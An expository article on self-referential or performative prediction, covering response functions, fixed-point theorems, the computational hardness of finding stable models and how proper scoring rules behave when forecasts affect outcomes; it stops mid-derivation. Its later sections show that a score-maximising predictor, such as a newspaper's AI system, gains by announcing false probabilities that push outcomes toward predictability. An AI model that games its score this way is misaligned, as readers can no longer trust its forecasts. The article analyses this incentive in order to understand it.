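# Self-referential prediction: self-consistent forecasts and what it means to learn them

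## What changes when a prediction affects the thing it predicts?

Self-referential prediction concerns forecasts that help to cause, or to prevent, the events they describe. Many forecasts have no such influence. Publishing the date of an eclipse, for example, does not change when it happens. But a newspaper that reports a high risk of a bank run may prompt depositors to withdraw their money, and a lender that rates an applicant as risky will charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) uses the lending example and adds that traffic predictions change traffic and that predictions of share prices change what people trade. It calls such predictions "performative", a term still used in machine learning. A forecaster making a performative prediction cannot first work out what will happen and then announce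 it, because what will happen depends partly on the announcement.

Economists and sociologists met this problem well before computer scientists did. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, partly because data were poor and economic mechanisms irregular, and partly because people react to forecasts. As Leonard (2010) recounts in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, Morgenstern held that consumers would react to a forecast in ways that made it false, whereas an astronomer's prediction has no effect on the stars. He compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty trying to outguess each other, which he called "an endless chain of reciprocally conjectural reactions and counter-reactions" (quoted in Friedman (2014), *Fortune Tellers*). Twenty years later the American sociologist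 Robert K. Merton described the opposite effect. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a solvent, well-run bank that fails in 1932 because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent. The bank is a counterexample to Morgenstern's claim that reactions make any widely accepted forecast false, because the depositors' reaction made the forecast come true.

### The response function

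The *predictor* is the person, institution or trained model that makes the forecast. The *state* is the situation just before the forecast, such as a bank's accounts and the mood of its customers. The *outcome* is what the forecast is about. For a given state, the *response function* r maps each prediction p that the predictor might announce to the outcome r(p) that would follow. If p is a probability, then r(p) is the probability of the event once p is public.

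A prediction p is a *fixed point*, or self-consistent, if r(p) = p, which means it is accurate when announced. Ordinary forecasting is the special case in which nobody hears the forecast or acts on it, so r takes the same value for every p, and that value is the only fixed point.

A yes-or-no forecast has only four possible response functions. Two are constant, and each of those has one accurate answer. Both answers are accurate if the outcome copies the forecast, and neither is if the outcome reverses it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, offers a plausible explanation for copying and reversal. Bank runs involve people who do what they expect others to do (he calls them "trackers"), and traffic jams involve people who do the opposite ("hermits"). For example, drivers who hear that a bridge will be jammed may avoid it and leave it clear, while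 a forecast of a clear bridge may attract enough drivers to jam it. If the forecaster can state a probability, a value between 0 and 1 can be accurate even when both "yes" and "no" would be wrong. Fixed-point theorems give conditions under which such a value must exist.

A *self-defeating* prediction becomes false because it is announced. A *self-fulfilling* prediction is accurate at least partly because it is announced. A forecast that the sun will rise tomorrow is therefore a fixed point but not self-fulfilling. We can't tell from r alone whether a fixed point is self-fulfilling, because r doesn't include what would have happened if the predictor had kept quiet. Writers on social prediction distinguish "private" predictions, which the forecaster keeps to herself, from "public" ones. Usage varies, though. Merton required a self-fulfilling prophecy to start out as a false belief, and he mentioned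 its counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

The response function r also depends on who makes the forecast. Palacio-Vera makes this point about a 1954 model by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in which suppliers adjust to a published price forecast. Suppliers who fully believe the forecast produce a different price from suppliers who half believe it, so each degree of belief has its own accurate forecast. To find the accurate forecast, a forecaster has to know both the market and her own credibility in it. This is demanding, and in most practical cases it is safer to assume that the predictor does not know r.

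### A bank run with three accurate forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a small example with numbers. A newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers take this into account when they decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is then

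r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are the solutions of r(p) = p. The p on each side cancels, leaving (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) = 0, so the only fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Apart from a negligible dip below p = 0.01, r(p) increases with p, so forecasting a higher chance of a run makes a run more likely.

| Announced probability p | Probability of a run that follows, r(p) | Error of the announcement |
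|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | too low |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | too high |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
| 0.75 | 0.772 | too low |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | none |
| 1 | 0.946 | too high |

So three different forecasts would each be accurate for the same bank, with the same accounts and depositors, and a run is nine times as likely under the highest forecast as under the lowest. Suppose that the probability of a run would have been 0.1 if the newspaper had printed nothing. A forecast of 0.9 is then close to Merton's case, because publishing it makes an initially wrong forecast accurate. A reader who compared forecasts with events over many such banks would find a newspaper that always announced 0.9 as reliable as one that always announced 0.1.

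Why care about fixed points at all, if they can be this bad? Oesterheld and colleagues answer that without some limit on the gap between p and r(p), the real probability could be far above or below the published one, and readers could draw no useful conclusion from it. At a fixed point they can rely on the number. The authors treat this as a standard of honesty, and they acknowledge that one may also want a predictor to choose good fixed points over bad ones. (They use "self-fulfilling" as another word for a fixed point, which is broader than the sense above and would take in the sunrise.)

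### What ordinary learning takes for granted

Most machine learning predictors are trained by *supervised learning*, which means learning from labelled examples. A lender, for example, has records of past applicants, each pairing a description of the applicant, x, with a label, y, for whether the applicant repaid. An algorithm searches a family of candidate predictors for one with a low *loss*, a number that measures how far the predictions fall from the labels. The lender wants accurate predictions for future applicants. Using past records to get them is justified by the assumption that past and future cases come independently from a single, fixed probability distribution.

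The standard definition of success here is *PAC learnability*, for "probably approximately correct", which goes back to Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. A learning problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough random examples, has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a predictor whose error rate is within ε of the best achievable. The same algorithm must work for every underlying distribution and for any error margin ε and failure probability δ the user picks, however small. Valiant also required that the running time grow no faster than a polynomial in quantities such as 1/ε and 1/δ.

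This is possible for a reason that breaks down later. Suppose a learner has a list of N candidate predictors, one of which is perfect, and discards every candidate that gets any example wrong. A bad candidate, with an error rate above ε, survives one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and survives m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that at least one bad candidate survives is therefore at most N·e^(−εm), which is δ or less once m reaches (1/ε)·ln(N/δ). For 1,000 candidates, an error margin of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, 231 examples are enough.

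A learner can choose among candidate predictors with fewer examples than candidates because each example tests every candidate at once. The record of one applicant's default counts against every candidate that would have predicted repayment, including those no lender ever used. This is valid only if the applicant would have defaulted whichever candidate the lender had used. Loizos Michael's *Introspective Forecasting* (2015) points out that several supervised learning frameworks assume this without stating it. They place the learner outside the environment, so its predictions don't affect the correct label. Even in models where an adversary inspects the learner's current hypothesis and picks the hardest case for it, the label of that case doesn't depend on what the learner then predicts.

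Without the assumption, a learner can infer less from a mistake. Imagine a navigation service that forecasts which of three roads, A, B or C, will be the most congested this evening. It announces A, drivers avoid A, and B jams. A supervised learner would record B as the correct answer. But announcing B might have sent drivers to C, and announcing C might have sent them back to A, in which case no announcement would have been accurate. Michael concludes more generally that after a wrong prediction, the learner can infer that this prediction was wrong for this state, but not that predicting the observed outcome would have been right.

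A single observation reveals less when the forecast influences the outcome. If the forecast has no influence, there are three possibilities for the evening, and one observation settles which holds. If it does have influence, a response function specifies an outcome for each of the three announcements, which allows 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possibilities. Learning that "A" leads to B rules out 18 and leaves nine. Among those nine, B is an accurate forecast in only three, and in four there is no accurate forecast at all. A success is more useful than a failure, because if the service announces A and A jams, then A is a fixed point for that state, although B or C might be one too.

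Probability forecasts have the same problem in a milder form. In the bank example, a newspaper that published 0.3 in many identical situations would see runs in 24.6% of them. Changing the forecast to 0.246 would leave it wrong by nearly as much, because r(0.246) is about 0.195. Observations made under one announcement are evidence about r only at that announcement. To learn about r at other values, the predictor has to announce something different and observe the result, or assume something about the shape of r.

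### From single predictions to whole models

A lender deploys a model that scores every applicant, so Perdomo and colleagues describe feedback at the level of the model rather than of individual predictions. Let θ be the model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the joint probability distribution of case descriptions and outcomes that results from using the model to make decisions. The function D is called the *distribution map*. In supervised learning, D is constant, meaning that the choice of θ does not affect the data.

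Their simplest example is a biased coin with a visible mark x, equal to +1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θx. The actual probability is 0.5 + μx + εθx, where μ is the real information in the mark and ε is the strength of the feedback (not the error margin above). If μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and the first model has θ = 0, it predicts 0.5 for every coin, and coins marked +1 come up heads 70% of the time. An analyst who fits a new model to those data will choose θ = 0.2 and predict 0.7 for these coins, but once that model is in use, the frequency rises to 74%. Predicted and actual probabilities agree only at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where both are 75% for coins marked +1 and 25% for coins marked −1. At that value of θ, each individual prediction is a fixed point of its own response function.

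The correspondence is this simple because only the outcomes respond to the prediction. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats that case separately and uses medicine as an example. A forecast of heart disease may change a patient's treatment and habits, and so the chance of disease, but it cannot change the age and smoking history the forecast was based on. Each patient description therefore has a response function of the kind defined above, and the distribution map is the collection of these functions. The general map also covers cases where the descriptions themselves respond. Loan applicants who know what raises their score may change their descriptions before they apply, so that a new model changes who appears in the data as well as what happens to them. The general map can also cover traffic, where the delay on one driver's route depends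 on the predictions given to all the other drivers.

Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge a limit to this generality. The map must not change over time, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same distribution both times. Borrowers who had learned from the first deployment how to get round the model, or depositors who had learned to ignore the newspaper, would violate that condition.

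## When does a self-consistent prediction exist, and can it be computed?

A forecast of a single probability always has a fixed point if r is continuous, which means that r has no sudden jumps. Let the gap r(p) − p be the difference between the probability that results from an announcement and the probability announced. At p = 0 the gap is at least 0, because r(0) is a probability and can't be negative. At p = 1 the gap is at most 0, because r(1) can't exceed 1. The gap is continuous because r is, so by the intermediate value theorem it is zero for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. At that p, r(p) = p.

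The argument can also be drawn. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) credits the drawing to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. The horizontal axis of a square shows the announcement, and the vertical axis shows the outcome. r(0) is marked on the left edge and r(1) on the right edge. Any unbroken curve between these points must meet the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and each meeting point is a fixed point. The curve for the bank run meets the diagonal three times.

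### Commodity prices and election polls

Simon published his argument in 1954, the same year that Grunberg and Modigliani published their model of a commodity market. All three wanted to refute the claim that accurate social forecasts are impossible because the public reacts to them. As Palacio-Vera summarises the market result, an accurate public forecast exists whenever an accurate private one is possible, provided that the price depends continuously on the forecast and stays within bounds. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the hard part of social prediction is making the private forecast.

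Suppose that wheat farmers who believe a forecast of P dollars plant enough to bring the price to 12 − 0.5P dollars. The only accurate forecast is then 8 dollars. If the farmers instead expect the average of the forecast and last year's price of 10 dollars, the price will be 9.5 − 0.25P dollars, and the accurate forecast falls to 7.60 dollars.

Simon, who according to Perdomo had learned of the problem from the economist Friedrich Hayek, applied the argument to election polls. Some voters join the side that a poll shows ahead (a bandwagon effect), and others rally to the side that is behind (an underdog effect). Suppose candidate A would get 55% of the vote without a published poll, and each point above 50% in a published forecast adds half a point to A's share. A pollster who publishes 55% will be wrong, because A will get 57.5%. The accurate forecast is 60%, because the ten points above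 50% add five points to A's original 55%.

Now suppose that voters favour the underdog, so that each point the published forecast gives A above 50% lowers A's share by 1.5 points, and each point below 50% raises it by as much. Publishing 55% makes A lose with 47.5%. If the pollster had anticipated this and published 47.5%, A would have won with 58.75%, and publishing 58.75% would have cut A's share to about 42%. Each correction makes the error larger. This is Morgenstern's endless chain of reactions and counter-reactions, but a forecast of 52% would have been accurate, because it would have taken three points from the 55% A would otherwise get. The chain shows only that this way of searching for the fixed point fails.

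### More than one number

The intermediate value theorem doesn't apply to forecasts over three or more outcomes, because each forecast is a list of probabilities rather than a single number. By *Brouwer's fixed-point theorem* of 1911, however, every continuous map from a closed, bounded and convex region into itself has at least one fixed point. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The possible forecasts over three outcomes form a triangle, those over four form a solid pyramid, and so on, and all these shapes are closed, bounded and convex. So, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, a continuous r has a fixed point however many outcomes there are.

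A fixed point may not exist if the region is not convex or not closed. For example, a flat ring is not convex because it has a hole, and rotating it by a quarter turn moves every point. Closedness can matter in practice. If r(p) = (1 + p)/2, the only fixed point is p = 1, so a forecaster whose employer forbids claims of certainty has no accurate forecast to give.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't determine how many fixed points there are or where they lie. *Banach's fixed-point theorem* of 1922 settles both questions under the stronger assumption that r shrinks distances. This means that for some number L below 1, the outcomes of any two announcements p and q are at most L times as far apart as p and q. There can't be two fixed points, because r would leave the distance between them unchanged. If the forecaster starts with any forecast and keeps replacing it with the outcome it would produce, each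 replacement multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most L. In the bandwagon election L is 0.5, and the forecasts run 55, 57.5, 58.75, 59.4 and so on towards 60.

Banach's condition is sufficient but not necessary. The strong underdog effect stretches distances by a factor of 1.5, yet the election still has a single fixed point, because a falling line can cross the diagonal only once. But when the condition fails, there can be several fixed points. In the bank run, r stretches distances by a factor of about 1.2 around the fixed point at 0.6, which allows other fixed points on either side.

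### Is continuity a fair assumption?

Economists took up the 1954 results quickly. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), John Muth built on them in his 1961 paper on rational expectations, the hypothesis that people's forecasts agree on average with the relevant economic theory. Philosophers and mathematicians were more critical. In 1982 the Norwegian mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon was not justified in using continuous variables. He also doubted that mathematics alone could establish any fact about society, even a fact about what is possible, and called the proof redundant because published election forecasts had already come true. Simon answered his critics in the same issue of the journal *Inquiry* and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

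Aubert is right that Brouwer's theorem requires continuous variables. Votes come in whole numbers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Barrow (1998) repeated the point in *In short*, a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, writing that the theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". But in a large electorate this makes little difference. Suppose that forecasts are numbers of votes, and that raising the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than k votes. The gap, meaning the result minus the forecast, is at least zero at the lowest possible forecast and at most zero at the highest. Raising the forecast by one vote lowers the gap by at most k + 1, so for some forecast the gap is within (k + 1)/2 of zero. In the strong underdog election k is 2, so some whole-number forecast misses by at most one vote, even with a million voters.

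This calculation requires a limit on k, which is a claim about voters. Aubert's second objection has more force here, because the theorem depends on a condition that can't be checked mathematically. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), published alongside Aubert's article, similarly argues that the real burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological", resting on assumptions about people. The charge of redundancy is weaker. A pollster whose forecasts come true may have had no effect on the vote, so past successes don't show that an accurate forecast exists when people do react.

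The sociologist Richard Henshel argued in 1995 that continuous reactions are so unlike real social behaviour that the 1954 results rarely apply. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a general model of exchange under uncertainty. It found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. But a response averaged over many people with different tipping points is often close to smooth, so it would be too strong to conclude that reactions are usually discontinuous. Continuity is hardest to defend where one person or one rule determines the response.

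### When the response jumps

Suppose a government guarantees all deposits whenever the published risk of a bank run exceeds 50%, and a run is certain without the guarantee and impossible with it. Then r(p) = 1 if p is at most 1/2, and r(p) = 0 otherwise. No forecast is accurate, because any forecast of 1/2 or less leads to a certain run and should have been 1, while any forecast above 1/2 leads to no run and should have been 0. On Simon's drawing, the curve jumps across the diagonal without touching it.

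If the government phases the guarantee in between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51, so that the risk of a run falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, r is continuous again and p = 0.5 is a fixed point. But a newspaper that published 0.505 instead would cause a risk of 0.25. Continuity is enough for an accurate forecast to exist, but if r is steep, a forecaster who is slightly wrong about r may still publish a forecast that is badly wrong.

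The function r can lack a fixed point only if it jumps downward. If r never decreases, it has a fixed point however much it jumps. Continuity therefore matters only when forecasts are self-defeating, meaning that a higher forecast can make the event less likely. For example, if depositors run exactly when the forecast probability of a run exceeds 1/2, r jumps upward from 0 to 1, and forecasts of 0 and 1 are both accurate.

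If a forecast can only be "yes" or "no" and the outcome always reverses it, no forecast is self-consistent, and continuity arguments don't apply. The essay *Fixed points and free will* considers an agent who is told the probabilities of its own next actions and then chooses at random, with odds that depend on what it was told. If that dependence is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some announced probabilities will match the agent's actual odds. Without continuity, according to the essay, probabilities are no better than yes-or-no forecasts.

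### What randomising can restore

A forecaster facing the all-or-nothing guarantee could choose its announcement at random. Suppose it announces 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A run follows every 0 and never follows a 1, so each announcement is as wrong as it could be, even though the average announcement, 0.5, matches how often runs happen. The forecaster does better by choosing with equal probability between 0.50 and 0.51. Both round to 50%, and half of the forecasts precede a run, so a reader who rounds to the nearest 10% would find nothing wrong. But a reader who checked the forecasts of 0.51 separately would find that no run followed any of them.

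So randomising can restore agreement on average, without making any single announcement accurate. It works despite the jump in r because the overall frequency of runs is a weighted average of r(0.50) and r(0.51), which varies smoothly with the weights. Perdomo studies forecasters of this kind when people respond to the number drawn, and his results do not require continuity. His guarantees concern averages over a chosen collection of tests, so their usefulness depends on which tests the collection includes.

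Publishing odds can make an accurate forecast possible even when any forecast of a single outcome would be wrong. If a forecaster tosses a coin between "jam" and "clear" and broadcasts only the word, the drivers who defeat every forecast about their bridge will still prove it wrong every evening. If the broadcast is "a 50% chance of a jam" instead, some drivers will stay away and others won't, and the forecast may well be accurate. This works only if the drivers respond smoothly to the odds. If the government applies its deposit guarantee whenever the published odds exceed 50%, publishing odds doesn't help, because the government's response still changes abruptly at that threshold.

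The randomness can also come from the world. If the government tosses a coin when the forecast is exactly 1/2, then r(1/2) = 1/2 and that forecast is accurate. A 1941 theorem by Shizuo Kakutani extends Brouwer's result to cases like this, where the response at a jump may take any value between those on either side. Reflective oracles, a construction for programs that reason about one another, also randomise at a threshold.

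*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) makes the contrast between exact and average agreement precise with two versions of a theorem about forecasts. In the deterministic version, the response is continuous and there is a single forecast that no response can improve on. This version is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The randomised version replaces the single forecast with a random choice among forecasts and allows a small error. It is equivalent to von Neumann's minimax theorem, which concerns the best randomised strategies in finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A computer can find such strategies quickly by linear programming, but finding the fixed points in Brouwer's theorem is much harder.

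### Computing a fixed point when r is known

A fixed point is easy to find when the forecast is a single probability. If r(1/2) is above 1/2, there is a fixed point between 1/2 and 1. Otherwise, there is one between 0 and 1/2. Repeating this test at the midpoint of the remaining interval halves the interval each time, so 20 steps locate a fixed point to within a millionth.

This doesn't carry over to forecasts of several quantities that affect one another, such as the delays on many roads. If a forecast for one road is too high, the fixed point may still lie on either side of it, because the right value depends on the forecasts for the other roads. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten roads with 100 possible forecasts each give 10²⁰ combinations.

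A standard proof of Brouwer's theorem contains a search method, and the method's weakness explains what computer scientists mean by *PPAD*. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, which can be divided into a grid of tiny triangles. Each corner in the grid is a forecast, and we label it with an outcome (1, 2 or 3) that the forecast gives some probability and that turns out no more likely than announced. There is always such an outcome, since probabilities add up to 1. The search looks for a tiny triangle whose corners have all three labels. For a forecast in or near that triangle, no outcome can turn out much more likely than announced, so none can turn out much less likely either, and the forecast is nearly a fixed point.

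We can find a triangle with all three labels by treating each tiny triangle as a room and each edge with labels 1 and 2 at its ends as a door. A room with all three labels has one door, and any other room has two or none. Someone who enters from outside and keeps walking through new doors never has a choice of route and never visits a room twice, so the walk must end in a room with all three labels or back outside. Because the outer boundary has an odd number of doors, at least one walk ends inside. The method always works, but for a precision of n binary digits there are about 4ⁿ rooms, and the walk may pass through a large share of them.

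PPAD (short for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs") is the class of search problems in which a short program describes an enormous set of paths, one end of a path is given, and the task is to find another end, which must exist. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it belongs to the class and a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for the whole class. ("Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.) Finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, is PPAD-complete. The better-known NP-completeness fits badly here because it concerns whether a solution exists, and a fixed point of a continuous r always exists.

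### How much stretching makes the problem hard

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, show where the search becomes hard. They look for a whole model that is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data its deployment produces. Such a model is a fixed point of *retraining*, which replaces the deployed model with the best model for the resulting data. The key quantity is ρ = Lβ/α, where L measures how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit, β how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change, and α how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer together, so Banach's theorem applies.

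Finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1. The proof is a *reduction*, which translates a problem already known to be hard into this one. Let x be a list of d forecasts, each between 0 and 1, and let the loss be half the squared distance between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose that announcing x produces the outcomes g(x). The best forecasts for those outcomes are g(x) itself, so retraining replaces x with g(x). With this loss, α = β = 1, and ρ is the largest factor by which g can stretch distances.

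Now take any continuous map T from lists of forecasts to lists of forecasts, and define

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x),

where λ is a small positive number. The map g goes only a small part of the way from x to T(x). If T stretches distances by at most a factor of 10 and λ = 0.001, then g stretches them by at most 0.999 + 0.01 = 1.009. But g(x) − x = λ(T(x) − x), so g and T have exactly the same fixed points, and an algorithm that could handle every gently stretching g could handle T as well. The cost is in precision. To find an x that T moves by at most 0.01, the algorithm has to find one that g moves by at most 0.00001.

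Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem is hard even when the response is a simple *affine* map, here of the form g(x) = x − λ(Ax + b), where A is a fixed table of numbers and b a fixed list. If the forecasts could take any value, a fixed point would be a solution of the linear equations Ax = −b, which a computer can solve quickly. The problem is hard because forecasts must stay between 0 and 1. When g(x) falls outside these limits, the best allowed forecast is the nearest one inside. At the fixed point, each of the d forecasts may be at 0, at 1 or in between, which gives 3ᵈ possible patterns. The problem is also hard when this box is replaced by another convex region, such as a ball, if the required precision is fine enough, and two parameters are then sufficient.

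How close the hard cases come to 1 depends on the error ε that the user will accept. A model is approximately stable if switching to any other allowed model would reduce the loss on the current data by at most ε, as estimated from the slope of the loss. The results below use ordinary (Euclidean) distance.

| Range of ρ | Cost of finding an approximately stable model |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining succeeds, in a number of steps that grows like log(1/ε)/(1 − ρ) |
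| Up to 1 | A modified form of retraining needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε |
| Up to 1 plus a small multiple of ε⁴ | Time polynomial in the number of parameters and in log(1/ε) |
| Up to 1 plus a small multiple of ε | Time polynomial in 1/ε |
| Up to about 1 + 68ε | PPAD-hard |

The fourth row is based on a 2025 result by Jelena Diakonikolas, and together with the last row it leaves little room for improvement. Both limits on ρ exceed 1 by a multiple of ε, so a better algorithm could change only the multiple, unless every problem in PPAD is easy. For an error of 0.001, the hard cases begin at or below ρ = 1.07, and a user who accepts a larger error can tolerate more stretching. The third row covers a much narrower range, but its running time grows far more slowly as the user asks for more digits.

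All this assumes that PPAD contains problems with no fast algorithm. Nobody had proved this as of January 2026, when Anagnostides and colleagues called fast algorithms for its hardest problems unlikely. They also give a result that doesn't need this assumption, for algorithms that have no formula for the response and can only submit a model and see what retraining returns. In the worst case, any such algorithm needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed error and with ρ only slightly above 1. The proof uses the same mixture of x and T(x). Each trial reveals only T(x), so a lower bound that Hirsch and co-authors proved in 1989 for general maps also applies here. Their bound is proportional to ((1/ε − 10)K)^(d−2), where d is the number of parameters, K measures how quickly T(x) − x can change, and ε is the allowed distance between x and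 T(x). For ε = 0.05, K = 2 and twelve parameters, that is about ten trillion trials, up to a constant factor.

These are worst-case results that rely on maps built to be difficult. Real responses may have structure that makes the problem easier. In *strategic classification*, for example, people alter their own descriptions, at some cost, to get a better decision from a published classifier. Finding a stable classifier is PPAD-hard if the institution can also set those costs, for instance through audits and penalties. Whether it is hard in the usual version, where the costs are given, is an open question, though Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that this version is easier.

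## Does rewarding accuracy produce self-consistent predictions?

A forecaster who is paid for accuracy might not announce an accurate forecast, even when one exists and she knows r well enough to find it. The standard ways of paying for accuracy make reporting honestly her best strategy when her forecast can't affect the outcome, but not when it can.

### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster announces probabilities p and outcome i occurs, a *scoring rule* gives her a score S(p, i). Let S(p, q) be her average score when the true probabilities are q. The rule is *proper* if no announcement scores better on average than the truth, meaning S(q, q) is at least S(p, q) for every p. It is *strictly proper* if every false announcement scores worse on average.

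One strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability announced for the outcome that occurred. Language models learn by minimizing the negative of this score. Another strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, which is twice the probability announced for the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain gets a quadratic score of 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it doesn't.

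For a yes-or-no event with true probability q, the average quadratic score for announcing p is

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The last term is a penalty for inaccuracy. The first two terms measure how predictable the event is. They add up to 1 if the event is certain to happen or certain not to, and to 0.5 if it is as uncertain as a coin toss. An ordinary forecaster has no control over q, so she does best by announcing p = q, which removes the penalty. But when q = r(p), a forecaster can also raise her score by making the event more predictable, and the gain may outweigh a small penalty.

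This happens in the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, where the accurate forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9.

| Announced probability of a run | True probability that follows | Predictability | Penalty | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.849 | 0.005 | 0.844 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.898 | 0.006 | 0.892 |

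The best-scoring announcement is 1, which scores 0.892 against 0.82 for the honest forecast of 0.9. It is false, because the true probability is then 0.946, and it makes a run more likely than any accurate forecast would. The logarithmic score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since the best announcement is then about 0.97 and the true probability about 0.94.

### Stable and optimal are different goals

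Machine learning has two names for what goes wrong here. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss of a model with parameters θ on a case Z, and recall that D(θ) is the distribution of cases that results from deploying that model. Perdomo and colleagues define the *performative risk* of a model as its average loss on the data it produces itself:

PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)].

A *performatively optimal* model θ_PO has the lowest performative risk. Compare its formula with that of a performatively stable model, θ_PS:

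θ_PO = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)]

θ_PS = argmin_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(Z; θ)].

The formulas differ only in the distribution. In the first, the data change with each model we consider, whereas in the second they stay fixed as those produced under the deployed model while we look for a better one. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, compares the setting to a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. An optimal model is the best first move for a player who anticipates the response. Stability corresponds to a game in which both players move at once and neither would change its move after seeing the other's.

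When the model is a single forecast and the loss is a strictly proper score with its sign reversed, stability and self-consistency are equivalent. A forecast p* is stable if no other forecast has a higher average score when the true probabilities are r(p*). Under a strictly proper score, the forecast r(p*) has a higher average score than any other in that case, so p* is stable exactly when p* = r(p*). This assumes that the forecaster can announce any probabilities. A model with only a few parameters can be stable because no other parameter values score better, and still be wrong about many individual cases.

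The biased coin from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference between the two goals. With the same numbers as before (μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2), the stable model accurately predicts 75% heads for coins marked +1. The optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 1/3, so it predicts 83.3% for these coins, while the true frequency is 76.7%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.183 against 0.188 for the stable model, because its predictions make the coins more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

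Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss is strongly curved and not too steep. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that without such conditions, the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of all. For example, let θ be a number between −1 and 1, let deploying θ produce the observation z = 0.75θ, and let the loss be ½θ² − θz. The best model for a given z is θ = z, so the only stable model is θ = 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at θ = 0.

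The result changes if we add ½z² to the loss, which makes it half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The added term doesn't depend on the model, so it never changes which model fits a given set of data best. But it changes the performative risk to about 0.03θ², which is lowest at 0, so the stable model goes from having the highest risk to having the lowest. Designers can ignore such terms if they care only about stability, but not if their system minimises performative risk.

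### Why optimal forecasts are almost never accurate

One might hope that a better scoring rule would avoid the problem. To see why this is difficult, let G(p) = S(p, p) be the average score of an accurate forecast. For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at ½. Every strictly proper rule has a curve G that bends upwards like this (though its lowest point may be elsewhere), and the score for announcing p when the truth is q is the height at q of the line that touches the curve at p:

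S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

The curve lies above all these lines, which is why honesty pays when q is fixed. Now let q = r(p). As the forecaster raises p, her average score changes at the rate

G″(p)(r(p) − p) + G′(p)r′(p).

The first term draws her towards accuracy, and it vanishes at a fixed point. The second term is her incentive to influence the outcome. It multiplies r′(p), the effect of the announcement on the true probability, by G′(p), the value to her of a higher true probability. Unless the second term is also zero at the fixed point, she can gain by announcing a different probability. Under the quadratic score, it is zero only if the fixed point is exactly ½ or r has zero slope there.

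Oesterheld and colleagues show that such coincidences have probability zero if r is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions. In that sense, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point. Even when a change in the forecast always produces a smaller change in the true probability, the fixed point may not be optimal. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response of this kind that has only that fixed point, but for which some other announcement scores better. For example, r(p) = 0.9p + 0.06 has its only fixed point at 0.6, with a quadratic score of 0.52. Announcing 1 produces a true probability of 0.96 and a score of 0.92.

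How wrong can an optimal forecast be? Setting the rate of change above to zero gives

p − r(p) = r′(p) · G′(p)/G″(p).

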